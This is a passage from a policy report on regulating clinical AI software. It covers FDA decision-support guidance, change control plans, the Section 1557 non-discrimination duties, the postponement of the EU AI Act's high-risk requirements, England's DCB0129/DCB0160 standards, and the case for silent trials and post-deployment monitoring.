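The last row is new. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define when only one option is "clinically appropriate". That leaves much to the developer's judgement. Abram's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the FDA will also not enforce the rules for certain prediction software. In the same week, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

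A significant change to software that is still regulated as a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the developer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can release those changes without another review. The FDA's authorisation does not show whether the new version works on a particular hospital's patients.

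A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals and other healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision support tools, whether or not the tools count as medical devices. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. A hospital that only searched for such inputs could miss a tool like the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although the general prohibition would still apply.

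### What European and UK rules require

The EU's AI Act classes many AI-based medical devices as high-risk and sets requirements for their risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, the EU's existing device law still requires medical device manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. The European Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate the device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

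In England, two clinical safety standards cover health software even when it is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the NHS organisation that installs the software. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that ran its AI silently and used the results to prepare its DCB0160 safety case. The standards give a hospital a reason to run a silent trial, though they do not specifically require one.

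### Lighter or stricter oversight?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions the law did not require and held back useful software. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* says that many European providers put off using AI scribes because they are unsure which rules apply. In *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact*, Matea Deliu, a chief clinical information officer in London, says she "will never deploy" if she waits for rigorous academic evidence from every start-up. Participants in the same discussion preferred to deploy, monitor and adjust.

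That approach depends on monitoring that often does not exist. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies that evaluated clinical AI after development, and few of those monitored a system in live use. There is little evidence that even authorised devices benefit patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a 2026 study that linked only 34 cleared AI devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and just three to trials that measured outcomes such as death or readmission. The researchers could have missed unregistered studies, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

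Requiring large trials is easiest to justify for software that makes or triggers a decision with little time for review. For a tool that drafts routine letters, years of trials might not prevent enough harm to justify the expense. A short silent trial is a more reasonable minimum for both, since it exposes no patient to the model's advice and can catch basic faults such as the wrong file format. Small hospitals may lack the staff to run one, so developers could build silent running and logging into the software they sell.
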